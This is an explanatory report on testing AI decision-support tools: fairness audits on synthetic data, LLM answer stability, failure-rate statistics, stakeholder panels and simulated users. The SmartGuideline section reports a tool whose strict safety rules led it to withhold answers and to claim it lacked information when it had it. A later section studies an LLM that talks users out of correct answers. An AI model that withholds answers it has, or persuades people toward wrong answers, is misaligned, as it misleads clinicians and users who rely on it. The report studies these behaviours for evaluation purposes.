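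The simplest version assumes that, within an occupation, race is unrelated to savings or loans. Suppose a tool approves drivers with more than $5,000 in savings, and 60 percent of white drivers but 40 percent of Black drivers have that much. If half the drivers are white and half are Black, both groups will have an approval rate of 50 percent in the joined data. The 20-point gap that the test was supposed to find will not appear.

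On three public datasets, most of the fairness measures from the joined data were close to the real ones, sometimes within 0.01. But Ramineni and colleagues made the two halves by splitting complete datasets, so the halves matched better than a bank's records and a census would. In the data on American incomes, one of the linking columns was a person's relationship to the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife" that almost reveal sex. Occupation predicts race much less well. The researchers acknowledge that the problem has no single solution without extra assumptions, and they suggest that future work calculate the whole range of possible answers.

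Privacy protection adds more error. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures on privacy-protected synthetic data differed from the originals by less than 0.1 on average, and concludes that such data can be enough for an audit. Whether it is enough depends on how large a gap between groups the audit allows. The example stage gate for benefit applications allowed 5 percentage points, and an error of 0.06 could make a 10-point gap look like 4 points and pass.

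Testers should also choose the groups before they see any synthetic data, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, they can too easily report only the groups that the generator reproduces well. They should base the choice on the decision the tool will inform. For an energy tariff, the relevant groups might be renters and owners, or large and small households.

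### Where synthetic cases beat real ones

A single valid example, however, is enough to show that a tool has a fault. If a tool recommends penicillin for an invented patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, it has a serious fault, even if the rest of the dataset matches real patients poorly. The case only has to be possible and have a clear right answer. The test can't show how often the fault will matter. TORTUS's guardrail against hostile instructions, for example, addressed a weakness that real users rarely exploited. Passing the test also doesn't rule out faults that nobody thought to look for.

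Synthetic cases are especially useful for rare emergencies. If one call in 10,000 to a health line involves a particular poisoning, a set of 5,000 real calls has about a 60 percent chance of containing none. A toxicologist can write 50 synthetic ones in a day or two, including callers who don't know what they swallowed.

Synthetic cases also let testers change one attribute and keep everything else the same. A city can submit the same benefit application twice, once from a Dutch citizen and once from a Moroccan citizen. If the tool reliably scores them differently, nationality must be the cause. Real applicants almost never come in such pairs. But equal scores don't prove the tool is fair. It may penalise people from a neighbourhood where many Moroccan citizens live, and this test would miss that because both applications list the same neighbourhood.

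The person who writes a synthetic case can build in the right answer. With real applications, experts may disagree about which ones deserved investigation, and the records may contain past mistakes. *FairSelect* (2026) uses synthetic data to test methods meant to make medical predictions fairer. Each dataset contains one known kind of bias, such as a symptom that predicts illness differently in two groups, so the researchers can check whether a method corrects the bias it was designed for. A method that fails on such a simple dataset is unlikely to do better in a hospital, where several biases may occur together and nobody knows which ones are present.

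## How is stability tested when the same question can get different answers?

A single synthetic patient with a penicillin allergy can expose a serious fault in a tool. If the tool handles that patient correctly once, that doesn't show that it always will, because a tool that runs on an LLM may give a different answer next time. The D-Hub's formula always returns the same score for the same inputs, although a small change in the weights can reverse its ranking.

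Stability has four parts that testers can check separately. The pass marks below are only examples, and a tool that could do serious harm would need stricter ones.

| Part | Procedure | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Staying up under load | Send synthetic requests at the expected peak rate for an hour, then at twice that rate | 99.5% finish within 15 seconds, and every finished case is in the database |
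| Repeating an answer | Run 500 cases ten times each on a busy server | Two runs of a case recommend the same action 98% of the time |
| Holding it when the wording changes | Have several future users write each question in their own words | Agreement is at most 2 points lower than for exact repeats |
| Holding it when an irrelevant detail changes | Change one detail per case, such as the writer's tone | The same limit, applied to each kind of detail separately |

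### Why identical questions get different answers

An LLM writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. It gives every possible next piece a score, and the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. The probability of picking piece *i* is:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here *y_i* is the score of piece *i*, and *T* is a setting called temperature. If there are only two possible pieces, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the piece with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

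*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that answers can vary even under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring next token and so should give the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order of the calculations, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

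Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested whether two small models gave the same answer to a repeated prompt at a temperature of zero. They sent the same prompt 20 times for each of twelve combinations of model, settings and prompt. All 20 answers matched in every combination when the server had no other traffic, but four of the twelve combinations produced more than one answer when it did. Testers should therefore repeat prompts on the kind of server the tool will use, at a realistic level of traffic.

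### Staying up under load

To plan a load test, testers need to know how many requests the tool will handle at once. Suppose 600 caseworkers each send ten requests an hour, and each request takes 12 seconds. The tool would then receive 100 requests a minute and have about 20 in progress at any moment. If everyone logs on at nine o'clock, the peak could be several times higher. The D-Hub's twelve evaluators could hardly have created that much traffic, so their good rating for responsiveness is weak evidence that the tool would stay responsive after a public launch.

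Testers should also check that the tool has saved its work, because a success message can be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents order tests and drugs in a simulated hospital. The benchmark reported an order to the agents as successful if its format was readable. When the researchers sent one of these orders to the actual record software, the software accepted it at one address and rejected it at another.

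### Ten thousand answers from SmartGuideline

SmartGuideline, made by the company AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions by looking up passages in official UK guidance on treatments and medicines. In the AI Airlock, AutoMedica ran 1,000 clinical queries ten times each and compared the answers, as MHRA reports:

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words | 0.58 |
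| ROUGE | Longer sequences of words | 0.69 |
| BERT | Meaning | 94% |
| SBERT | Meaning | 97% |

Identical answers would score 1 on BLEU, so the lower scores show that the wording varied. MHRA concluded that most of the variation was in phrasing rather than content, but these scores can't establish that.

Suppose a 40-word answer recommends 5 mg of a drug, and the next answer is identical except that it recommends 50 mg. They share 39 of 40 words, and their BLEU score is about 0.93. A harmless rewording could easily score 0.58, so the dangerous change would look more consistent.

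Scores for meaning have a similar weakness. They convert each text into a list of numbers and measure how closely the lists match. This works well for detecting whether two texts are about the same subject, but a text and its opposite usually are. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three such methods, which gave scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) had already described studies in which negated sentences scored high. SmartGuideline's answers are longer than these phrases, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a single "no" would probably affect the score of a longer answer even less.

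### Comparing the recommended action

A better method is to reduce each answer to the action it recommends and count how often the actions agree. For SmartGuideline, that could mean recording the drug, dose, frequency, and whether to refer the patient. For a benefits tool, it might mean recording only whether to investigate.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each task in their simulated hospital five times and compared the orders placed. With the less consistent of their two models, at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the model placed any. In 28 of these tasks, the model changed something clinically important, such as a dose or the code for a test. In 26, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark scored all five runs as fails. The model was small and passed only 18 percent of its runs, so these rates are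 weak evidence about better tools, but they show how much variation a pass/fail score can hide.

Newer models can have the same problem. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more recent OpenAI model, five times on sets of clinical questions. Its overall score barely moved, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. But it gave exactly the same set of answers in all five runs for only 30 to 75 percent of questions, depending on the questions and on how the model got its evidence.

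The number of runs affects this kind of measure. Suppose a tool gives its usual recommendation 90 percent of the time and one alternative the other 10 percent. The chance of seeing both is 41 percent in five runs and 65 percent in ten, so a developer could make the tool look more stable by running it fewer times. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task disagree, which for this tool would be 18 percent regardless of the number of runs.

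Averages can also hide whether repeat runs tend to drop warnings or add them. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an LLM check real patients' records for unsafe prescriptions, with ten runs per patient. If the tool flagged a patient at first, it did so again 96.4 percent of the time, but an initial result of no flag was repeated only 62.9 percent of the time. A pharmacist who ran the tool twice would rarely see a warning disappear but would often see new ones.

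Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool, summarises hospital notes rather than recommending an action. Its developers ran the same synthetic notes through it 500 times. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the notes always supported the summaries' statements, but the completeness scores varied widely. An LLM judge gave those scores and was rerun along with the tool, so some of the variation may have come from the judge. Normand and colleagues separated the two sources of variation by having their judge score the same output repeatedly. The judge's scores varied only about a fifth as much as the tool's.

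The Safe Summarisation team then tried a more direct check. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as whether the patient has any allergies. An LLM answers each question from the notes and again from the summary. If only the notes contain an answer, the summary scores zero for that question, which is a good way to find omissions. However, the team compares the other pairs of answers with a BERT score, so "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" might count as a match. Fixed options such as "yes", "no" and "not stated" would avoid this.

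### Changing the words

SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral. But when a tester asked for the "referral criteria" instead, it gave no answer. Repeating either question ten times wouldn't have revealed this fault, which shows up only when the answers to the two wordings are compared.

MHRA calls it an omission when the tool has the information but fails to answer. The first version had omissions in 35 of 413 answers (8.5 percent), which MHRA attributes partly to strict safety rules that made the tool handle slightly different wording poorly. The second version had them in 5 of 436 (1.1 percent). MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the first figure as 35 of 333 (10.5 percent), but the improvement is large either way.

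MHRA's main report treats omissions as carrying no clinical risk, since they give the doctor no information to act on. Some workshop participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information. Their concern seems justified, because the first version sometimes told doctors it didn't have enough information when it did. A doctor could take that to mean that the guidelines don't cover the question.

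A rewording test needs exact repeats for comparison. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same medical evidence and asked about it in 6,614 pairs of questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it doesn't work. The models reached the same conclusion in 72.0 percent of these pairs. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the conclusions agreed 76.2 percent of the time, so the wording accounted for only about 4 of the 28 points of disagreement. The average text similarity was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the reworded pairs than for the repeats, so it barely reflected the extra disagreement.

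Accuracy can miss such changes too. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models that answer questions about tissue images, yet it changed 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Such changes can offset each other in overall accuracy but still matter to the patients whose diagnoses change.

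A tool could pass all of these tests by always giving the same advice. *SCORE* (2026), a method for testing tools that advise on natural hazards, checks for this by also changing details that should change the answer, such as the location or whether the hazard is a flood or a wildfire.

### Changing details that shouldn't matter

Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant before testing whether they change a tool's answer. A patient's sex doesn't matter for a broken finger but does for abdominal pain. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides simple instructions for creating variants with an LLM, such as swapping only the patient's gender or making the patient sound less sure.

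*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used similar variants to compare five older models with physicians. Both judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5 percent). When the patients used more colourful language, GPT-4o's agreement fell by 10 percentage points.

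Colourful language might make a symptom sound worse, which could justify different advice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians gained 0.8. This comparison favours the physicians because it excludes every case where their majority advice changed. But it shows that the models often changed their advice when most physicians did not.

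Normand and colleagues added one line to each record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black. The tool's average scores were almost identical, at 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, but changing that line could still have improved the advice for some patients and worsened it for others. To find out, testers need to compare each patient's recommendations across the three versions and check whether they differ more than recommendations from repeated runs of an identical record.

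### What zero failures mean

SmartGuideline's second version gave no made-up or unsupported content in 436 answers, compared with 23 cases (5.3 percent) for ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT-4o is now old, so its error rate is mostly of historical interest. SmartGuideline's result is more useful, but it doesn't mean that the tool never produces such content.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one answer is fine is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent answers are all fine is:

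$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers can set this equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a tool gives *n* answers without a failure, testers can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any failure rate high enough that such a run would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Answers with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in 10,000 answers |
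|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2,200 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 436 | 0.7% | 70 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

For more than about 30 answers, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same rate. The first row applies to a small panel. If twelve people try a tool and none of them encounters a particular problem, the problem could still affect about one user in five.

AutoMedica chose its sample size to detect a difference from ChatGPT-4o, which it expected to make things up about 5 percent of the time. Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many more questions. Participants in MHRA's workshop wanted developers to agree on acceptable rates before approval. Under the formula, a developer needs about 3,000 answers without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Even a tool that fails only once in 3,000 answers on average would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once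 in that test.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit for 436 answers rises from 0.7 to almost 0.9 percent. The answers must be independent too, so AutoMedica's 10,000 answers to 1,000 queries can't count as 10,000 separate trials. If the tool misreads a guideline, it may make the same mistake in all ten answers to a query.

Finally, the 0.7 percent limit applies only to questions like those in the test. AutoMedica took its questions from the same kinds of official guidance that the tool searches, so most of them probably had an answer there. Doctors will also ask about rare combinations of diseases or new drugs that the guidance doesn't cover, and an LLM may be more likely to make up an answer when it can't find one.

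## What can a stakeholder panel find, and what do its ratings miss?

A tool that gives the same answer every time can still confuse its users or take more time than they have. Testers need people to find such problems, and who they need depends on the problem. For instance, an expert can tell whether medical advice is sound but is a poor judge of whether patients will understand the questions that led to it. A panel can have up to four jobs.

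| Job | Who can do it | What they do | What they can't judge well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the content | Independent experts in the field | Compare the tool's advice with their own | Whether a layperson understands the tool |
| Try the tool | Future users, including those least at ease with computers | Complete set tasks while saying what they are thinking | Whether the advice is correct |
| Judge acceptability | People the decisions will affect | Say which data, uses and errors they would accept | How often the tool makes errors |
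| Judge the fit with the organisation | Managers and staff who know the daily routine | Check time, training, equipment and who acts on the output | Whether the people affected will accept it |

The D-Hub's twelve evaluators did several of these jobs at once, but a Canadian team plans to divide them up. *Integrating Gait Analysis and AI Into Knee Osteoarthritis Care* (Lindsay and Astephen Wilson, 2026) describes a study for a tool that would advise on knee replacements. The researchers first interview 5 to 10 surgeons and, if the surgeon and patient agree, sit in on consultations, because what surgeons say they do may differ from what they do. Patients, administrators and policy-level decision-makers join in the next phase. In the last phase, 5 to 10 people from each main user group try a prototype on synthetic patients, over about three rounds. The researchers state that none of this tests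 the accuracy of the tool's predictions or its effect on patients.

### What experts miss

The Digital Assessment Routing Tool (DART) asks people with back, joint or muscle pain about their symptoms and directs them to a service, such as emergency care, physiotherapy or a self-management programme. Its developer, Optima Health, commissioned five consultant clinicians to check it. Lowe, Hanuman Sing and colleagues (2021) report in *Usability Testing of a Digital Assessment Routing Tool* that the clinicians entered symptoms from 98 scenarios, including complex cases and warning signs of serious disease. They marked each recommendation as correct, arguably correct or one they disagreed with. After the developers made changes, accuracy improved in a second round, and the panel recommended that DART proceed to further research.

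Then 22 members of the public tried the tool. In *Usability Testing of a Digital Assessment Routing Tool for Musculoskeletal Disorders*, Lowe, Browne and colleagues (2022) report that 8 of the participants' 50 assessments ended in a wrong recommendation. One error occurred because a participant selected the wrong body part. The other seven came from two screening questions, about inflammatory disease and the nervous system, which people with ordinary pain answered in a way that triggered an unnecessary medical referral. One participant explained, "So I read weakness, not severe weakness."

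The clinicians hadn't found this problem. Lowe and colleagues think experts recognise a condition from its pattern and don't have to puzzle over each question as a patient does. The clinicians also worked from written scenarios, so they never had to decide whether their own leg was weak or severely weak.

A Brazilian tool shows a similar gap between experts and health workers. *Development and Implementation of a Decision Support System* (Marcolino, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) describes software that advises primary care teams on high blood pressure and diabetes in a poor, largely rural region. Seven outside experts used it for two weeks: two cardiologists, an endocrinologist, a primary care doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a physiotherapist. They assessed its content, stability and suitability for local conditions, among other things, and found it intuitive enough to use without training.

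The health workers disagreed about the training. Thirteen of the 25 doctors had used no technology at work before the project. After six months, 96 health workers rated the tool from 1 to 5 and gave it a median score of 4 for overall satisfaction. But when asked whether it avoided significant delays, doctors gave a median of 2, nurses 3 and other staff 4. Stability scored only 3 overall. One doctor said a consultation with the software took 30 minutes, and some health departments allowed only 15.

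A single satisfaction score would have hidden the delays, and the overall median of 3 for delays understates how much they bothered doctors. In focus groups, the researchers went through the software screen by screen and asked which fields to remove. Everyone wanted to keep all of them except the details of hospital admissions, so users didn't offer an easy solution. If the tool needs all those fields, either doctors need more time or other staff have to enter the data, and a panel of clinical experts can't decide that.

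### The case for quick panels

Van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025) defend small, fast panels in *Welzijn.AI*. Welzijn.AI is a voice-controlled chatbot that asks older people about their mobility, pain and mood, so that carers can notice a decline. Its developers argue that a new tool needs repeated feedback, and that a large sample, a formal protocol and an ethical review would slow each round too much. They interviewed six experts, held a design session with four people, and showed the interface to 20 older people with an average age of 83. Participants gave verbal consent, but there was no separate ethical review.

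The panel found faults. Many of the older people didn't understand the icons, and only 44 percent of their answers about whether the system was comprehensible were positive. A team can learn this in an afternoon and fix it the next day. But they saw only still images of a chatbot that people are meant to talk to, so the panel couldn't show whether it would understand their speech. Skipping the ethical review also becomes harder to defend once a panel moves from judging icons to having conversations about someone's pain or low mood.

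Calling everyone an "expert", as van Dijk and colleagues do, can also hide who is missing. In the design session, a representative of a carers' association and a robotics student stood in for informal carers. No older people attended, though the participants chose the values the design should serve. The older people ranked empathy first and transparency sixth among seven social qualities for the chatbot. Many of the other experts had major concerns about privacy, so neither group could have answered for the other.

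### The chance of meeting a problem

The zero-failure formula from stability testing also gives the chance that a panel finds a problem. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* panel members meets it is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Panel size | Problem affects 30% of users | Affects 5% | Affects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 5% |
| 12 | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| 22 | over 99% | 68% | 20% |
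| 59 | over 99% | 95% | 45% |

A panel of twelve will almost certainly encounter a problem that affects 30 percent of users, but it will more likely than not miss one that affects 5 percent, or 5,000 people in a service with 100,000 users.

The DART team began with five interviews because of a rule of thumb that five people expose about 80 percent of usability problems. The formula gives that figure if each problem affects about 28 percent of users. Five interviews are therefore a good way to find obvious faults before paying for a larger test, but a poor basis for concluding that none remain.

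Even these figures hold only if the panel is a random sample of future users, which it almost never is. Suppose 10 percent of users rarely go online, and half of those can't get past the login page. That is 5 percent of all users, so a panel of twelve random users has a 46 percent chance of including at least one person with the problem. If the agency recruits through social media and gets only confident internet users, the chance is zero. If it makes sure that four of the twelve rarely go online, the chance rises to 94 percent. Choosing members deliberately can help a lot, provided the agency has guessed correctly which groups will struggle.

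DART's researchers set quotas for people who used the internet less than daily, but recruiting during the pandemic, they found only three, none of them over 75. Those three gave DART an average of 70.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 86.5 from daily users. Three people are too few to establish a difference, but the gap suggests that including more infrequent users would have lowered the panel's average rating.

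Panel members who encounter a problem also have to mention it. If only half do, a panel of twelve has a 26 percent chance of reporting a problem that affects 5 percent of users, compared with 46 percent if they all do. People may keep quiet because they blame themselves or don't want to offend the person who built the tool.

### Politeness towards the developer

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how far people favour a researcher's own product. They showed rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore the same short video on two identical phones. The interviewer said one phone used her new video player. Of 200 people, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. When a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator, 35 preferred her phone and 7 preferred the other.

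The researchers then made one video visibly worse, with a lower resolution and half the frame rate. Each row below covers 50 drivers.

| Interviewer | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed neither phone | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Local, claimed the worse one | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Foreign with translator, claimed the worse one | 27 | 19 | 4 |

The 27 to 19 result could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that drivers preferred the worse video. But the rise from 4 to 27 is too large to be chance. The students were less affected, though 10 of 50 still chose the worse video when the foreign interviewer claimed it as hers, compared with 1 of 50 when she didn't. The design can't separate the effect of her status from the effect of the translator.

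Detailed comments don't guard against this bias. One student, who had just watched two identical videos, praised the "better frame rate" on the interviewer's phone. Dell and colleagues conclude that people weren't simply lying to be nice and seem to have believed what they said. This is a problem for any development organisation that sends its own staff to ask poor farmers or clinic patients what they think of its app. The bias may take other forms elsewhere. They cite research from rural Kenya suggesting that people there may treat outsiders with suspicion.

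### High trust and wrong decisions

Ratings can mislead even when panelists answer honestly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 15 subjective measures for studies of people who make decisions with AI, including trust, comfort, enjoyment and satisfaction, but none of them measures whether the decision was right.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's ratings with their decisions. People looked at photographs of meals and judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. Half the photographs came with an explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other half with one that showed four pictures of similar meals. The table covers the 65 people who saw both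 kinds of explanation.

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. A panel that looked only at ratings would have chosen the list. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was right most of the time, so a panel would have had to look separately at the wrong recommendations to see the difference. The people in this experiment were online workers with no stake in the meals, so a hospital dietitian might behave differently.

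DART's results have a similar pattern.

| Round | People | Assessments | Correct recommendations | Recommendations people would trust | Average usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 91.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 87.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 79.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 78.8 |

In round 2, six of the eleven recommendations were wrong, but people said they would trust nine of the eleven, so they must have trusted at least four wrong ones. Usability scores were highest in the two rounds with mistakes and fell after the developers fixed them. This was probably because later rounds included more people who spoke English as a second language or seldom went online, and they gave lower scores, rather than because the fixes made DART harder to use.

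The DART team had set a target of 80 for the average score and reported 84.3. That average combines all five rounds, including scores for versions the developers had since replaced. The eleven people in the last three rounds averaged about 79. The shortfall is small and may be due to chance, but a stage gate should specify which version's scores count. The researchers found the mistakes by comparing every recommendation with the diagnosis the person had received from a clinician.

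*Validation of a Musculoskeletal Digital Assessment Routing Tool* describes the planned next step, a trial in which each patient uses DART and sees a physiotherapist on the same day, in random order. The patient receives only the physiotherapist's advice, and researchers later compare that advice with DART's hidden recommendation.

### Do newer studies agree?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. In the last conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about.

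When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the LLM with the good record talked 67 percent of them out of their correct answer, compared with 21 percent for the LLM that had been wrong every time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many panels put their members in the same position. A caseworker who tries a tool on ten invented applications, without correct answers to check it against, has little basis for rating its reliability. But feedback is also risky, because seeing the LLM's good record made students more willing to follow it when it was wrong. A panel that sees a tool get nine cases right may be less likely to question its answer on the tenth.

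Ratings can still be informative, though. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students followed the good and bad LLMs about equally (90 and 89 percent), yet they reported that the good one had been wrong less often. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that people trusted an advisor less, and were less willing to use the advisor again, when errors were present. Other trust scores are hard to interpret. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), overall trust didn't differ significantly between three kinds of AI support, which could mean that people trusted them equally or that the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough to detect a difference.

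Together, these studies suggest that a low rating is worth investigating, because people often have a reason for it. A high rating is much weaker evidence, since people also give high ratings to tools whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Better methods and what they cost

Panelists are less likely to answer out of politeness if the facilitator didn't build the tool and says so. The facilitator has to be paid and needs time to learn the tool, and developers hear complaints second-hand unless they watch a recording. Choosing a local facilitator is not enough, since the local interviewer in Bangalore also biased the drivers when she claimed a phone as her own. Dell and colleagues also recommend asking for facts rather than opinions, because "What would you do next with this application?" is harder to answer with mere politeness than "Do you find this useful?"

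Anonymous questionnaires may help too, but they limit what researchers can check. In Brazil, the ethics committee required them, so the researchers couldn't check whether health workers who used the software a lot were more or less satisfied than those who barely used it.

To measure decisions, testers need tasks with known answers, including some where they have made the tool give a wrong recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures the switch rate, which is how often people who disagree with the AI change their answer to match it. Testers should calculate this rate separately for right and wrong recommendations. If panel members switch 80 percent of the time when the tool is right and 75 percent when it is wrong, they are following it with little regard for whether it is right, however they rate their trust in it.

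Independent experts have to write these cases and agree on the answers, which is probably the largest expense. Testers must tell people beforehand that the test may involve some deception, and explain the errors afterwards so that nobody leaves with bad medical advice. A small panel can detect only large effects. With twelve people and four planted errors each, the share of errors caught has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is too wide to reliably detect the 15-point difference that Buçinca and colleagues found.

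The test may also make people look more careful than they will be at work. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong six times in 24. Errors that frequent give people good reason to stay alert, but a caseworker whose tool is wrong once in fifty times may stop checking. Testers can include fewer errors, but then they need more cases or more people.

Thinking aloud can have the same effect. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through the meal task, 8 preferred the similar meals, the opposite of the result when people worked silently. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud helps testers learn why people misread a question, but they should measure decisions in separate, silent sessions, which requires recruiting more people.

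Panel members should also score the tool on their own before they discuss it. Otherwise, a senior doctor who speaks first may sway everyone else's scores. In the Welzijn.AI design session, each person divided 100 imaginary dollars among possible features. The developer gave nothing to an on-off button or to agreements about who could see the data, while the carers gave substantial amounts to both. An average would have hidden this disagreement, but van Dijk and colleagues reported it. Separate scoring takes longer, and in a group of four, publishing each person's allocations makes people easy to identify. It can also leave developers with disagreements they have to resolve themselves.

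Finally, organizers should pay affected people to take part. A manager usually attends a panel during working hours, but a benefit claimant may lose wages or have to find childcare. Lindsay and Astephen Wilson offer their participants no compensation, so their panel may end up with only patients who have time to spare. Paying twelve people $30 an hour for three two-hour sessions would cost $2,160, which is little compared with the cost of most software projects. Payment could make people more eager to please, so the facilitator should tell them that it doesn't depend on their answers.

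### Does a panel have any power?

People disagree about whether panels give those affected a real say or merely make a tool look legitimate. Supporters can point to DART, whose panel led to changes that affect the advice people receive. The developers rewrote the two screening questions after users misread them, and added a box for extra comments after users said they couldn't describe all their symptoms.

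Sceptics would reply that the developer usually chooses the members, writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. By the time a panel sees a prototype, its members can improve the interface but can't question whether the project should go ahead. A benefit recipient might find a fraud-detection tool clear and still think the city shouldn't have it, but a usability questionnaire has no place to record that objection. Even open opposition may change little. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, objected to Smart Check, and the city went ahead with its pilot.

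The *Situate AI Guidebook* tries to get people to debate a tool before anyone builds it. Kawakami and colleagues observe that most guides to responsible AI are written as if the decision to build has already been made. Agencies also tend to put off awkward questions, such as whether suitable data exist, until they have invested too much to welcome an unfavorable answer. The guidebook contains 132 questions about goals, society and law, data, and governance. Participants use some of them to compare how agency leaders, frontline workers and residents see the problem, or what each group would call fair.

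Asking earlier makes "no" a realistic answer, a clear advantage over having a panel rate a finished product. But the guidebook supports a discussion, and the agency still decides. The advocates who helped write the questions could influence what officials discuss, but they have no vote on any particular tool. There is also little reason to expect agencies to use the guidebook just because it exists, since Kawakami and colleagues cite research suggesting that few organisations adopt such toolkits. When they published it, their partner agencies were still planning to try it.

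A veto would give panels real power, but twelve selected people don't represent everyone a service affects, and voters can't remove them as they can a city council. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency overrule the panel but require it to state in advance which decisions the panel can change, and to publish the panel's objections in full, with a written answer to each, before the next stage begins.

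## Can simulated people replace users and panel members?

A panel of twelve will more likely than not miss a problem that affects one user in twenty, and recruiting a bigger panel takes time. So some teams also test with simulated users, which are LLMs instructed to behave like people using the tool.

### How to build a simulated user

The instructions usually have four parts. For a chatbot that advises on housing benefit, they might be:

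| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Profile | A 62-year-old widow who rents a flat and cleans offices part-time |
| Goal | Find out whether she keeps her benefit if her adult son moves in |
| Hidden facts | Her son earns £900 a month. Mention this only if the chatbot asks about his income. |
| Speaking style | Short messages, no official terms, a few spelling mistakes |

Software passes messages between the chatbot and the simulated user until one of them ends the conversation, and testers then check the advice. This is a harder test than a written case because the chatbot has to ask for the hidden facts. A chatbot that never asks about the son's income may give the wrong advice, and testers would miss this problem if they supplied all the facts in one message.

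Some simulated users are more elaborate. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that people use as therapists on 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. Each patient has ten scores from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness and craving. When the chatbot sends a message, an LLM works out how the patient would interpret it, updates the scores and then writes the patient's reply. Between sessions, the LLM also writes a journal of the patient's week.

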